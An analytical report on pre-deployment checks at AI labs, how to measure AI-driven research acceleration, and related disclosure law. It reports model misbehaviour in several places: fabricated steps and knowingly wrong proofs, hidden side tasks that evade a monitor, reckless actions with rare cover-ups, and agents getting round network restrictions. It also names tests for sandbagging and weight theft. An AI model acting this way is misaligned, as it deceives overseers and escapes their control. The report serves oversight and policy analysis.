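A developer that publishes a finding weeks after its staff began using a model can point to checks it made before they started. Anthropic delayed internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for a day of tests, and OpenAI says it does a safety review before deploying a model internally. These checks happen before everyday use, which is early enough for the critics. But most of them test whether a model will misbehave, so a model can pass them and still speed up AI research.

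### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff could use a new model snapshot as soon as tests during training led the company to judge it ready. Anthropic notes that this let early snapshots work inside coding tools that can act without a person approving each step. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and the company worried that a misaligned model could damage its systems or act against its interests. So for the first time, it set aside 24 hours for a review before broad internal use.

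During those 24 hours, only a small testing group had access to the model, and nobody else could run it in agentic tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The table lists the assessments that Anthropic names and what each could show about AI research capability.

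| What staff did | What they were looking for | Bearing on AI research capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ran an automated audit of behavior in many invented situations, including a version that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested | Misbehavior, including any that the model hides during tests | None |
| Tested skills that would help a model evade safeguards | Ability to act unnoticed | None directly |
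| Checked for deliberately poor results on dangerous-capability tests | Hidden abilities | Indirect: shows whether capability scores are reliable |
| Measured how well the model reasons without writing its reasoning down | Thinking that monitors can't read | Indirect: reasoning is one part of research skill |
| Replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding work | Misbehavior in everyday tasks | The answers could also have shown how useful the model was |
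| Reviewed the model's recent behavior in training | Cheating and other warning signs | None |
| Tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or important cryptographic keys | Willingness to take part in theft | None |

None of these assessments measured how much the model would speed up research. The replay came closest because it used real work from inside the company. If staff had also graded the answers against Claude Opus 4.6's, they would have had an early comparison of the two models on the developer's own tasks. That comparison would have been conservative, since people had written the prompts for weaker models and would probably give a stronger model harder work.

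Anthropic held the review because the model seemed so capable, but whether staff could use it depended on how it behaved.

The reviewers found no evidence that the model consistently pursued goals of its own, and they recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with theft even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes made up steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. These false results affect research directly, because people have to spend time checking the model's work. Anthropic reports them as an honesty problem and does not estimate how much time the checking would take researchers.

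### Why a day of tests missed the worst behavior

Anthropic says it saw the most worrying behavior only later, while monitoring internal use. It observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In most of these, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases it appeared to hide what it had done. Anthropic says that when it first deployed these versions internally, it did not know how much risk they posed. It changed the training several times in response and believes the final model is much improved.

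The company gives several reasons for the failure. Its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long work sessions, where much of the danger lay. A small testing group could not reproduce the variety of tasks that a whole company gives a model. The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

The worst behavior was also rare, which is enough to make a short review unreliable. If a behavior occurs in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, so a 95% chance of seeing one would require at least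 three million sessions. A test designed to provoke bad behavior needs far fewer cases, but only if its designers correctly guess which situations will provoke it.

Even a larger sample might not have been enough. During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about one in 2,000 episodes, and Anthropic examined several hundred thousand episodes. Staff saw behavior loosely similar to the later incidents and were concerned, but they could not tell whether it would carry over to real use.

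Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models. It also plans to rehearse the tests beforehand, ideally on an even earlier snapshot, and to run more of them inside the tools its staff use. These changes should help with long sessions, but a one-day review can still miss rare behavior. The review will also still assess the same thing as before.

A longer review with more testers would catch more, but a long enough review would itself amount to internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore wants developers to rely less on tests before deployment and more on staged access, live monitoring and repeated authorization. Its concern is loss of control, but repeated authorization would work at least as well for the acceleration of AI research. After a month, for example, a developer could check how much research the model was doing and decide whether to keep allowing it.

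### OpenAI's review before internal deployment

In its November 18 post, OpenAI describes a main precaution for each stage of a model's life, in addition to the safety review between stages. It contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely for internal deployment, and guards against large-scale misuse and misalignment for external deployment.

OpenAI removes much of a model's containment when it moves the model from research to internal deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can then give the model access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and code, and other internal systems. OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring at this stage. It monitors mainly for attempts to bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorized destinations, so these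 checks would not flag a model that was excellent at research but stayed within its permissions.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the evidence behind the company's decisions to train and deploy models. Staff assess "the risk of consequential misalignment" by combining test scores with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and adversarial testing, in which automated auditors try to make a model misbehave. For the GPT-6.2 models, the tests cover whether agents bypass restrictions, mislead users, take improper actions, carry out unauthorized requests from other agents, or break OpenAI's rules for model behavior. None of these categories concerns the pace of research.

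OpenAI acknowledges that this evidence has limits. Models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they suspect a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results remained useful for comparing models. Monitoring during internal use is also incomplete, because monitors can miss misbehavior, and when a safeguard blocks an action, developers can't see what the model would have done next.

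The Safety Advisory Group's involvement in the stage review is optional, but the Preparedness Framework gives the group a fixed role. The framework could also delay or restrict internal use of a model because of its AI research capability. If a model under development reaches a Critical level, which the framework defines for AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. But the Critical level for AI self-improvement involves a fivefold speed-up, so a model that doubled the pace of progress would fall well short of it, and the High level requires only security controls.

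OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that the company's risk assessment "may" take place during development. OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Faster AI research could contribute to any of these, but the framework does not list it as a separate risk.

### A deployment that OpenAI paused and restored

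OpenAI had learned before July 2026 that a model can pass its tests and still cause problems in internal use. It gave some staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks, which Transformer identifies as the one that made headlines in May for its mathematics. The model's persistence helped it solve hard, open-ended problems, but OpenAI explains that it also gave the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and restored it only after building new evaluations and improving the safeguards.

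As with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI's tests before internal use missed problems that appeared in longer or more varied work. The limited rollout made it easier for OpenAI to withdraw the model, and the pause shows that OpenAI will give up a useful research tool, at least temporarily, when it misbehaves.

OpenAI based its decisions to pause and restore use of the model on the model's behavior. The restored model was at least as persistent a researcher as the company needed, and more trustworthy than before. That is a good outcome for someone worried about misbehavior, but the repair also made the model easier to use for the work that concerns people worried about acceleration.

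### Restrictions on Astra and safety cases for training

OpenAI's August restrictions were broader because they applied to research itself. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored a narrower, more secure way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

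The strictest rules applied to Astra. In mid-August, some of its training and evaluation runs met the new standards, but many remained on hold until staff moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. After its August 7 assessment of Astra's hacking skills, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all Astra use that involved tools. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach was false.

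OpenAI acknowledged that these measures slowed research. It estimated that monitored work needs 20% more computing power, so a fixed amount of computing power would support only 83% as much of that work (1 / 1.2). The slowdown was a side effect, because OpenAI had imposed the restrictions in response to Astra's hacking skills and the behavior of its agents. A model with the same research ability but weaker hacking skills would have faced looser rules. Researchers moved much of the displaced computing power to other models.

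OpenAI can now intervene faster. IT之家 reports that after an agent in training got around network restrictions on September 20, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a control system that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. But someone has to give that order, and the alarms that would prompt it are triggered by misbehavior.

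On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would add a check earlier than the review before internal deployment. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can make them as rigorous as those industries do, because models develop complex new behavior at each level of capability.

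OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends fixing training tasks that reward cheating, containing models securely, keeping records that nobody can alter, and using monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

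A safety case before training could be a strong check, since a model that never finishes training cannot speed up research. But this check, too, could leave out acceleration. A developer could show that a training run is well contained and will produce an honest, obedient model, and that model could still double the pace of research. To cover acceleration, the safety case would also need to include an estimate of how much faster research would go with the finished model, and a limit on how the company would use it if the estimate were too high.

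### How the checks compare

Of the checks in the table below, only Google DeepMind's safety case review is triggered by AI research capability. This is closer to what the critics want, but Gemini 3 Pro would not have triggered it, because the company placed that model below its AI research levels.

| Check | Timing | Subject | Power to stop use | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 24-hour review | Before broad internal use | Misbehavior | Research leaders could keep the block in place | Summary published 42 days after internal use began |
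| OpenAI's review between stages | Before internal deployment | Mainly alignment and monitoring | OpenAI can hold the model back | Process published; no duty to publish results |
| OpenAI's August restrictions | During training and internal use | Hacking skills and misbehavior | Staff can pause workloads | Announced while in force |
| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Alignment, containment and monitoring | A run without documentation could not continue | Early guidelines published |
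| Google DeepMind's safety case review | For large-scale internal use, once a model reaches an AI research level | Whether the risks are acceptable | The company would have to judge the risks acceptable | No duty to publish |

Only the companies themselves can stop internal use of their models. Anthropic has not published a standard for when research leaders would have kept Mythos Preview blocked, so outsiders can't tell how bad the results would have had to be. Anthropic's account of the review's failures is still valuable, because without it the public would know only that the model had passed.

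Outside verification has begun, but it has the same focus. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will work with some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests and Goodfire will analyze models during training, but none of the four has the task of measuring how much the models speed up research.

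The assessors also cannot decide whether staff may start using a model. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. That is long enough to find out whether the company's checks work in general, but a review before internal use has to finish in days. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and its choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

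METR's autumn review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine acceleration if a company lets them. But METR reviewed models that were already in use, and its work did not determine whether staff could use the next one.

### Whether the checks answer the critics

The checks partly address the concerns of Stix and colleagues, who feared two outcomes of unseen acceleration. In one, a company loses control of models that have learned to evade oversight. A review for misbehavior is the right kind of test for that danger, even if a 24-hour review is a weak one. The review also protects the research, because a misaligned model could quietly falsify experiments or steer researchers toward dead ends, according to Transformer.

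In the other outcome, a company gains an overwhelming lead with models that do what it asks. No test of obedience can detect that problem. In its alignment risk update on Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic assessed the danger that the model would take harmful actions on its own, and excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Staff were using the model widely at the time, including for research and for training other models. If the model did that work faithfully, none of the resulting acceleration would count as a risk in the update. Anthropic addressed acceleration separately in the system card, but published the card only after weeks of internal use.

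A model's good behavior can increase the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic writes that because Mythos Preview was so reliable, staff used it broadly, often with more permissions and less human involvement than earlier models. Suppose that a research project takes ten days and that people spend four of them checking the model's work. If they come to trust the model and cut the checking to one day, the project takes seven days and runs about 1.4 times as fast, even though the model is no more capable. A favorable review can therefore contribute to the acceleration that worries the critics.

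A defender of the developers might answer that faster research is not harmful in itself, since it also speeds up safety work and the danger comes from the models it produces. On this view, a developer that reviews every new model for misbehavior should catch a dangerous one, however quickly it was developed.

The argument that misbehavior reviews make acceleration safe assumes that the reviews are reliable and fast enough to keep up as development accelerates. Anthropic found the most serious problems with Mythos Preview by watching it at work for weeks. If the pace of progress doubled and the company replaced its models twice as often, staff would have half as long to observe each model before its successor arrived, unless they delayed the successor. OpenAI also expects that evidence strong enough to justify confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next, which would make the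 reviews harder.

Developers can also point out that their checks slow research down. The delay for Mythos Preview was only one day, followed by six weeks of internal use. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were longer and more costly, and Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any security incident. Delays this long can matter, but they come from incidents or a company's own planning. No published check requires a delay when a model turns out to be a very good researcher.

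OpenAI's leaders have since accepted part of the critics' argument. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They propose the same capability limits for all developers. Whenever a model was about to pass a limit, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards.

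Such a check would start from what a model can do instead of waiting for it to misbehave. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, which can matter a lot in research. For the first limit, OpenAI wants developers to show mainly that they can still monitor their models. A developer with excellent monitoring could meet that requirement and still use a model that doubles the pace of AI progress.

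## Whether AI research capability can be judged before internal use

A developer that wanted to restrict internal use because of a model's research ability would first have to measure that ability. Critics would like a finding before staff start working with the model. The developers' best reply is that some of the evidence doesn't exist until researchers have used the model. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what AI systems can do but can't show how much they speed up AI development. The company wrote that people need direct evidence from inside AI companies to know that.

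### The evidence behind the Mythos Preview finding

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the most weight to everyday use. Staff had used the model extensively and looked for work it could take over, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer reached this judgment by talking to employees and observing their research, and Anthropic admits that its basis is hard to show to outsiders.

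The table sorts the evidence in the card by whether Anthropic could have had it before February 24, when internal use began.

| Evidence | Result | Possible before internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research tasks | Model passed nearly every mark | Yes |
| Research problem set by outsiders | 4 of 5 key insights found | Yes, given enough time |
| Survey on replacing entry-level staff | 1 of 18 said the model already could | No |
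| Survey on productivity | About four times as productive as without AI | No |
| Examples of failure | Errors that an expert would probably have avoided | No |
| Trend in a capability index | Progress 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before | Yes for the scores, no for the model's own effect on progress |
| Interviews about the cause of the gains | Human research | Yes, but they concern earlier models' help |

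In earlier system cards, Anthropic used the automated tasks to rule out dangerous research ability, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked necessary skills. Mythos Preview no longer failed them, and in one task it made a piece of code run 399 times as fast, compared with 190 times for Claude Opus 4.6 in the standard setup. Anthropic equates a speedup of 300 times with 40 hours of human work. The model missed only the 40-hour mark for writing a new compiler, where it passed 77% of the complex tests and needed 90%. Anthropic could have run these tasks before anyone used the model for practical work, but the results could no longer rule out dangerous research ability, and the company did not use them in its finding.

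The outside test was more informative. Testers gave an early snapshot a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four insights. They also saw the model judge its own ideas poorly and draw overconfident conclusions. The problem was unusually well suited to AI because the model could quickly check whether an idea worked, and limited time restricted how many experiments it could run. Still, such a test doesn't require staff to have used the model first, so a developer with a stock of problems with unpublished solutions could learn a good deal before internal use, although it would have to keep replacing them as models improved.

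### What staff could and could not judge

Anthropic surveyed 18 people on whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. The respondents listed weaknesses that a short test would probably miss, such as trouble managing a vague task for a week or understanding the organization's priorities.

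A survey of 18 people is weak evidence even about opinion inside the company. If the 18 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of staff who thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague would run from under 1% to about 27%. Anthropic had clarified the question with respondents for Opus 4.6 but did not this time, and it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

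That earlier survey also had problems, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It had 16 respondents, and the lowest answer on offer to the main question was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who initially gave a higher answer, which could have pushed the result toward lower risk. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) adds that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR's own trials of AI's effect on software developers had already made it doubt that people can estimate such effects accurately.

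METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field. This helps the developers' case, because some of the evidence that persuaded an outside critic came only after release. But a lack of public reports is weak evidence about partial acceleration of research inside Anthropic, which outsiders would not see.

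The examples of failure in the Mythos Preview card also come from practical work. In one, a user asked for a technical tutorial and caught four factual errors over 38 turns, even after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory answers to a question it could have settled with one test. In a third, it reran the same code in about 160 experiments, most of them to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Anthropic chose these cases from internal complaints because they were typical and easy to share. They show real weaknesses, but because they come from complaints, they don't show how often the model succeeded.

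They also don't settle whether a model with these weaknesses could double the pace of research. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely by default, because it already devotes so much talent and computing power to the research that a dramatic acceleration would take either very broad ability or an extreme specialized skill. It thinks staff would notice such a skill. METR argues that a model that can't replace researchers could still dramatically accelerate their work. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously.

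Anthropic's second argument is an estimate that the fourfold productivity gain speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than 2, and that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If the required gain is 40-fold and the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is log 2 / log 40 ≈ 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress about 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times as fast, and the twelvefold gain that staff reported to METR in the autumn would make it about 1.6 times as fast. The conclusion depends heavily on the exponent, which Anthropic does not publish, and on a productivity figure that it could get only from people who had used the model.

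In the early weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or that the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. A finding from the second week might therefore have been too alarming.

### A "highly noisy and backward-looking" trend

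Anthropic also used its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to examine whether its models were improving faster than before. It calculates the index from the results of about 300 models from several companies on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The calculation uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Anthropic then fitted two straight lines, one for an earlier period and one for a later period, to the scores of its own best models over time. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of three models marked the break between them.

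Anthropic calls this kind of evidence "highly noisy and backward-looking". It is noisy because the line after the break is based on very few models, and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newest model precisely. The result can also depend heavily on where the break is placed. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, each three points better than the last, and the newest is suddenly six points better. If the break is at the previous model, progress has doubled, from one point a month to two. If the break is one model earlier, the later period covers nine points in six months, so progress is only 1.5 times as fast. If the newest score could be off by three points either way, the first ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 3 and the second anywhere from 1 to 2.

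The trend is backward-looking because it reflects how the company built its latest model, with help from earlier ones. Anthropic could have calculated the index before internal use of Mythos Preview began, but a steep rise up to that model would at most have shown that its predecessors were speeding up research. Anthropic could see Mythos Preview's own effect on the trend only after building another model with its help. Mythos 5, the next stronger model that Anthropic announced, came out 105 days after staff first received Mythos Preview.

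Since most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 lies above 2, the finding depended on why progress had sped up. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It considers this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive, though outside reviewers received more information. The company could have held these interviews before internal use, since they were about work already done.

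### The circularity in waiting for a doubling

If a finding requires an observed doubling in the pace of research, the developer can confirm it only after staff have used the model for research and the acceleration has begun. But the purpose of a check before internal use is to decide whether to allow that use.

A company can make months of extra progress before an index shows that progress has sped up. Suppose the index normally rises by 1.5 points a month and the rate then doubles to 3 points a month. After *t* months, the index is 1.5 × *t* points above the old trend. If measurement error is 3 points, the difference exceeds the error after two months, and if the error is 6 points, after four. By then the company has made two or four months' more progress than it would have at the old rate. Confirming that the doubling is sustained takes longer still, and at a company that replaces its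 models every few months, the model in question may be obsolete by then.

The circularity is weaker than it looks because Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects, and requires only a plausible link to automation. A company can base such an expectation, before internal use, on test results, its plans for computing power and its experience with the previous model. The other way to meet the threshold, replacing all research staff at competitive cost, doesn't depend on an observed acceleration either.

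Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it announced that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models. Under a rule that counted only past progress, it might have had to wait. But relying on expectations also gives the company more discretion than relying on measurements, because the policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be before Anthropic has to conclude that it expects one. Two careful people with the same evidence could therefore reach different findings.

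### Measurements that don't wait for a release

A company can track from month to month how much of its research is done by AI, whether or not it is about to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such figures in September 2026.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a person. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

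Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is practical to repeat every month but could introduce errors that are hard to detect. If a newer model rated its own contributions more generously than an older one did, the index would rise even if the work stayed the same. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. People could reduce that risk by rating a random sample of tasks themselves, or by having a single model re-rate the work from every month.

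Even an accurate index would not show how fast research was going, because the same value is compatible with a speedup well below the threshold and with one above it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, treats the result as the clearest sign so far that AI can speed up the development of later models. Suppose that the 26% is a share of working time and that AI speeds up only the work it leads. Even if AI finished that work instantly, research would be only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead makes the work it leads ten times as fast and the 64% on which it collaborates twice as fast, the total time falls to 0.10 + 0.64/2 + 0.26/10 ≈ 0.45 of what it was. Research is then about 2.2 times as fast, if computing power doesn't hold it back.

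OpenAI published a wider range of measures. It announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Besides the 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Researchers also asked for less help in a main internal support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance had declined. These last two signs are useful because they come from ordinary behavior rather than people's estimates of their own productivity.

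Each measure has another possible explanation, as OpenAI concedes for several of them. OpenAI's computing power also grew, which allows more experiments even without better agents. To estimate how often agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The estimated success rate could be too high if agents failed more often on the excluded tasks.

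The main advantage of both publications is speed. OpenAI published its mid-August figures on September 6, about three weeks later, and Anthropic published its August result on September 17. Both intervals are shorter than the 42-day reporting gap for Mythos Preview. A sudden rise in such figures could alert outsiders to an acceleration even if they knew nothing about the model that caused it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist was already worried about the pace and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time the company released its figures.

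### Forecasts before training

A developer could forecast a model's research ability before training it, using the planned computing power, recent gains in algorithms and the performance of earlier models. This would cost little and leave months to prepare. The developer would also have to state its expectation before it had a new research tool that it wanted to keep using. The main drawback is that a detailed forecast could reveal the developer's plans to competitors.

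A forecast is likely to err by missing a sudden jump. Someone who extended Anthropic's older trend would have underestimated Mythos Preview, because progress turned out to be at least 1.86 times as fast. Human research caused the jump, so Anthropic's own researchers might have foreseen part of it, but an outside forecaster could not have. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with the safety buffer in its first policy.

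METR recommends tracking leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on inputs to AI research. These would help if acceleration is gradual. A developer could also update its forecast during training when early signs appear, as they did for Mythos Preview. Because new models arrive every few months, it could soon compare several forecasts with the results and publish the size of the errors. Until it has such a record, a reassuring forecast is a poor reason to allow unrestricted use, but an alarming one is a good reason to prepare.

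### Lower warning thresholds

Anthropic writes in its policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. For example, one threshold might be AI making research 1.5 times as fast, and crossing it might trigger more frequent findings and tighter monitoring. The next model would then face stricter checks from its first day of internal use, even if nobody could yet measure its effect. This would avoid much of the circularity, because the company would act on evidence about one model before deploying the next.

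METR's autumn estimate shows how a lower threshold can give a clearer answer. Its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it doesn't settle whether progress had doubled. But the whole interval is at or above 1.5, so a warning at that level would have been justified if AI had caused the increase.

The drawback is more false alarms. A company might tighten its controls because of extra computing power or a lucky choice of benchmarks, and staff who saw several warnings come to nothing could stop taking them seriously. Anthropic has already had trouble with a lower threshold. According to its policy page, it split its AI research threshold into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration. Within a year, the lower level had become so hard to rule out that Anthropic stopped relying solely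 on that judgment and turned to its sabotage risk reports.

A warning threshold would work better if it were based on something the company can count. For example, Anthropic could have set one at 10% of research led by AI, and would have passed it sometime between February and August. But that figure would be easier to manipulate, because staff could describe a task to make the AI's role seem smaller.

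### Wider internal access in steps

A developer could also give a new model to a small group first, measure its effect on their work, and then decide whether to extend access. This would provide evidence from real research while limiting how much the model speeds up research during the measurement. Staff could assign tasks at random to the new model or its predecessor to avoid relying on people's impressions.

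A rough calculation suggests that this need not take long. Suppose that the new model lets people finish tasks 1.5 times as fast, and that the time they need varies from task to task by a typical amount (a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm). The company would need about 60 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Twenty researchers who each completed three tasks a week would finish in two weeks, which is a third of the reporting gap for Mythos Preview.

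A short trial could underestimate a new model's effect, because people may need more than two weeks to learn to use it well. It could also overestimate the effect, because a company might choose enthusiastic volunteers or tasks that suit the model. The trial would measure time per task, so the developer would still have to work out what the result meant for overall progress, using something like the uncertain exponent in Anthropic's calculation.

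Stepped access slows research for everyone outside the trial, although they can still use the older model. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests the slowdown would be modest, since researchers quickly moved most of the displaced computing power to other models. For the same reason, stepped access is more useful for measuring acceleration than for preventing it. It is also the remedy a competitive company is most likely to cut short, because each promising result strengthens the argument for giving the model to more people.

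### Provisional findings revised on a schedule

The remaining option is to publish a finding on the first day of internal use, label it provisional, and revise it on fixed dates. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic might have reported on February 24 that its automated tests could no longer rule out dangerous research ability, but that it did not expect the model to cross the threshold. It could have revised this finding after two weeks, using the first staff reports, and again after six weeks, when it had looked into the early claims of major contributions.

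The second of those findings would have been the most likely to be a false alarm, because staff were then overestimating some of what the model had done. The first could have understated the new model's usefulness if the company assumed it would be only slightly more useful than the old one. A range, such as a speedup between 1.1 and 1.8, would convey this uncertainty better than a yes or no. Readers could also see from the revisions whether the company's first estimates tended to be too low, and adjust for that next time.

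Each revision takes staff time, and a company may soften its first estimate to avoid a public reversal. Thorough outside review of every version would be impractical. METR began its official review of the Opus 4.6 finding on March 6 and published it 63 days later, on May 8. It published two versions, one assessing the original text and the other accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The review applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by the time it appeared, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 73 days.

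## Reporting on internal use to governments, evaluators and the public

Three sets of rules affect who outside a company receives its early findings: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027; and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice on how developers can comply. None requires a developer to publish a finding when its staff start using a model. California and New York require developers to send the state a confidential summary every few months, and it is unclear whether the AI Act covers internal use at all.

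### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers of such models if the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Public |
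| Transparency report on a model, with summaries of risk assessments | By the time the developer deploys the model | Public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

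A developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a promise about internal use becomes binding once it is in the framework. But the law sets no minimum standard for these promises, as Delaney and colleagues point out. For internal models, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only risks from circumventing oversight, which the law gives as one example of the internal-use risks a framework must address.

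SB 53 is clearer than Anthropic's policy about partner access. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the partners who had Claude Mythos Preview before April 7 mainly used it to find flaws in their own software, the transparency report was due by the day they got access. If they were mainly evaluating the model for Anthropic, their access did not count as deployment. Anthropic described the early access as a research program, which doesn't establish which purpose was primary.

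The quarterly summary is the only regular report that SB 53 requires on models in purely internal use, and it may leave out faster AI research. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research is not one of the three, so a developer that concluded a model had doubled the pace of its research could leave this out of the summary if it saw no foreseeable path from the speedup to such an incident.

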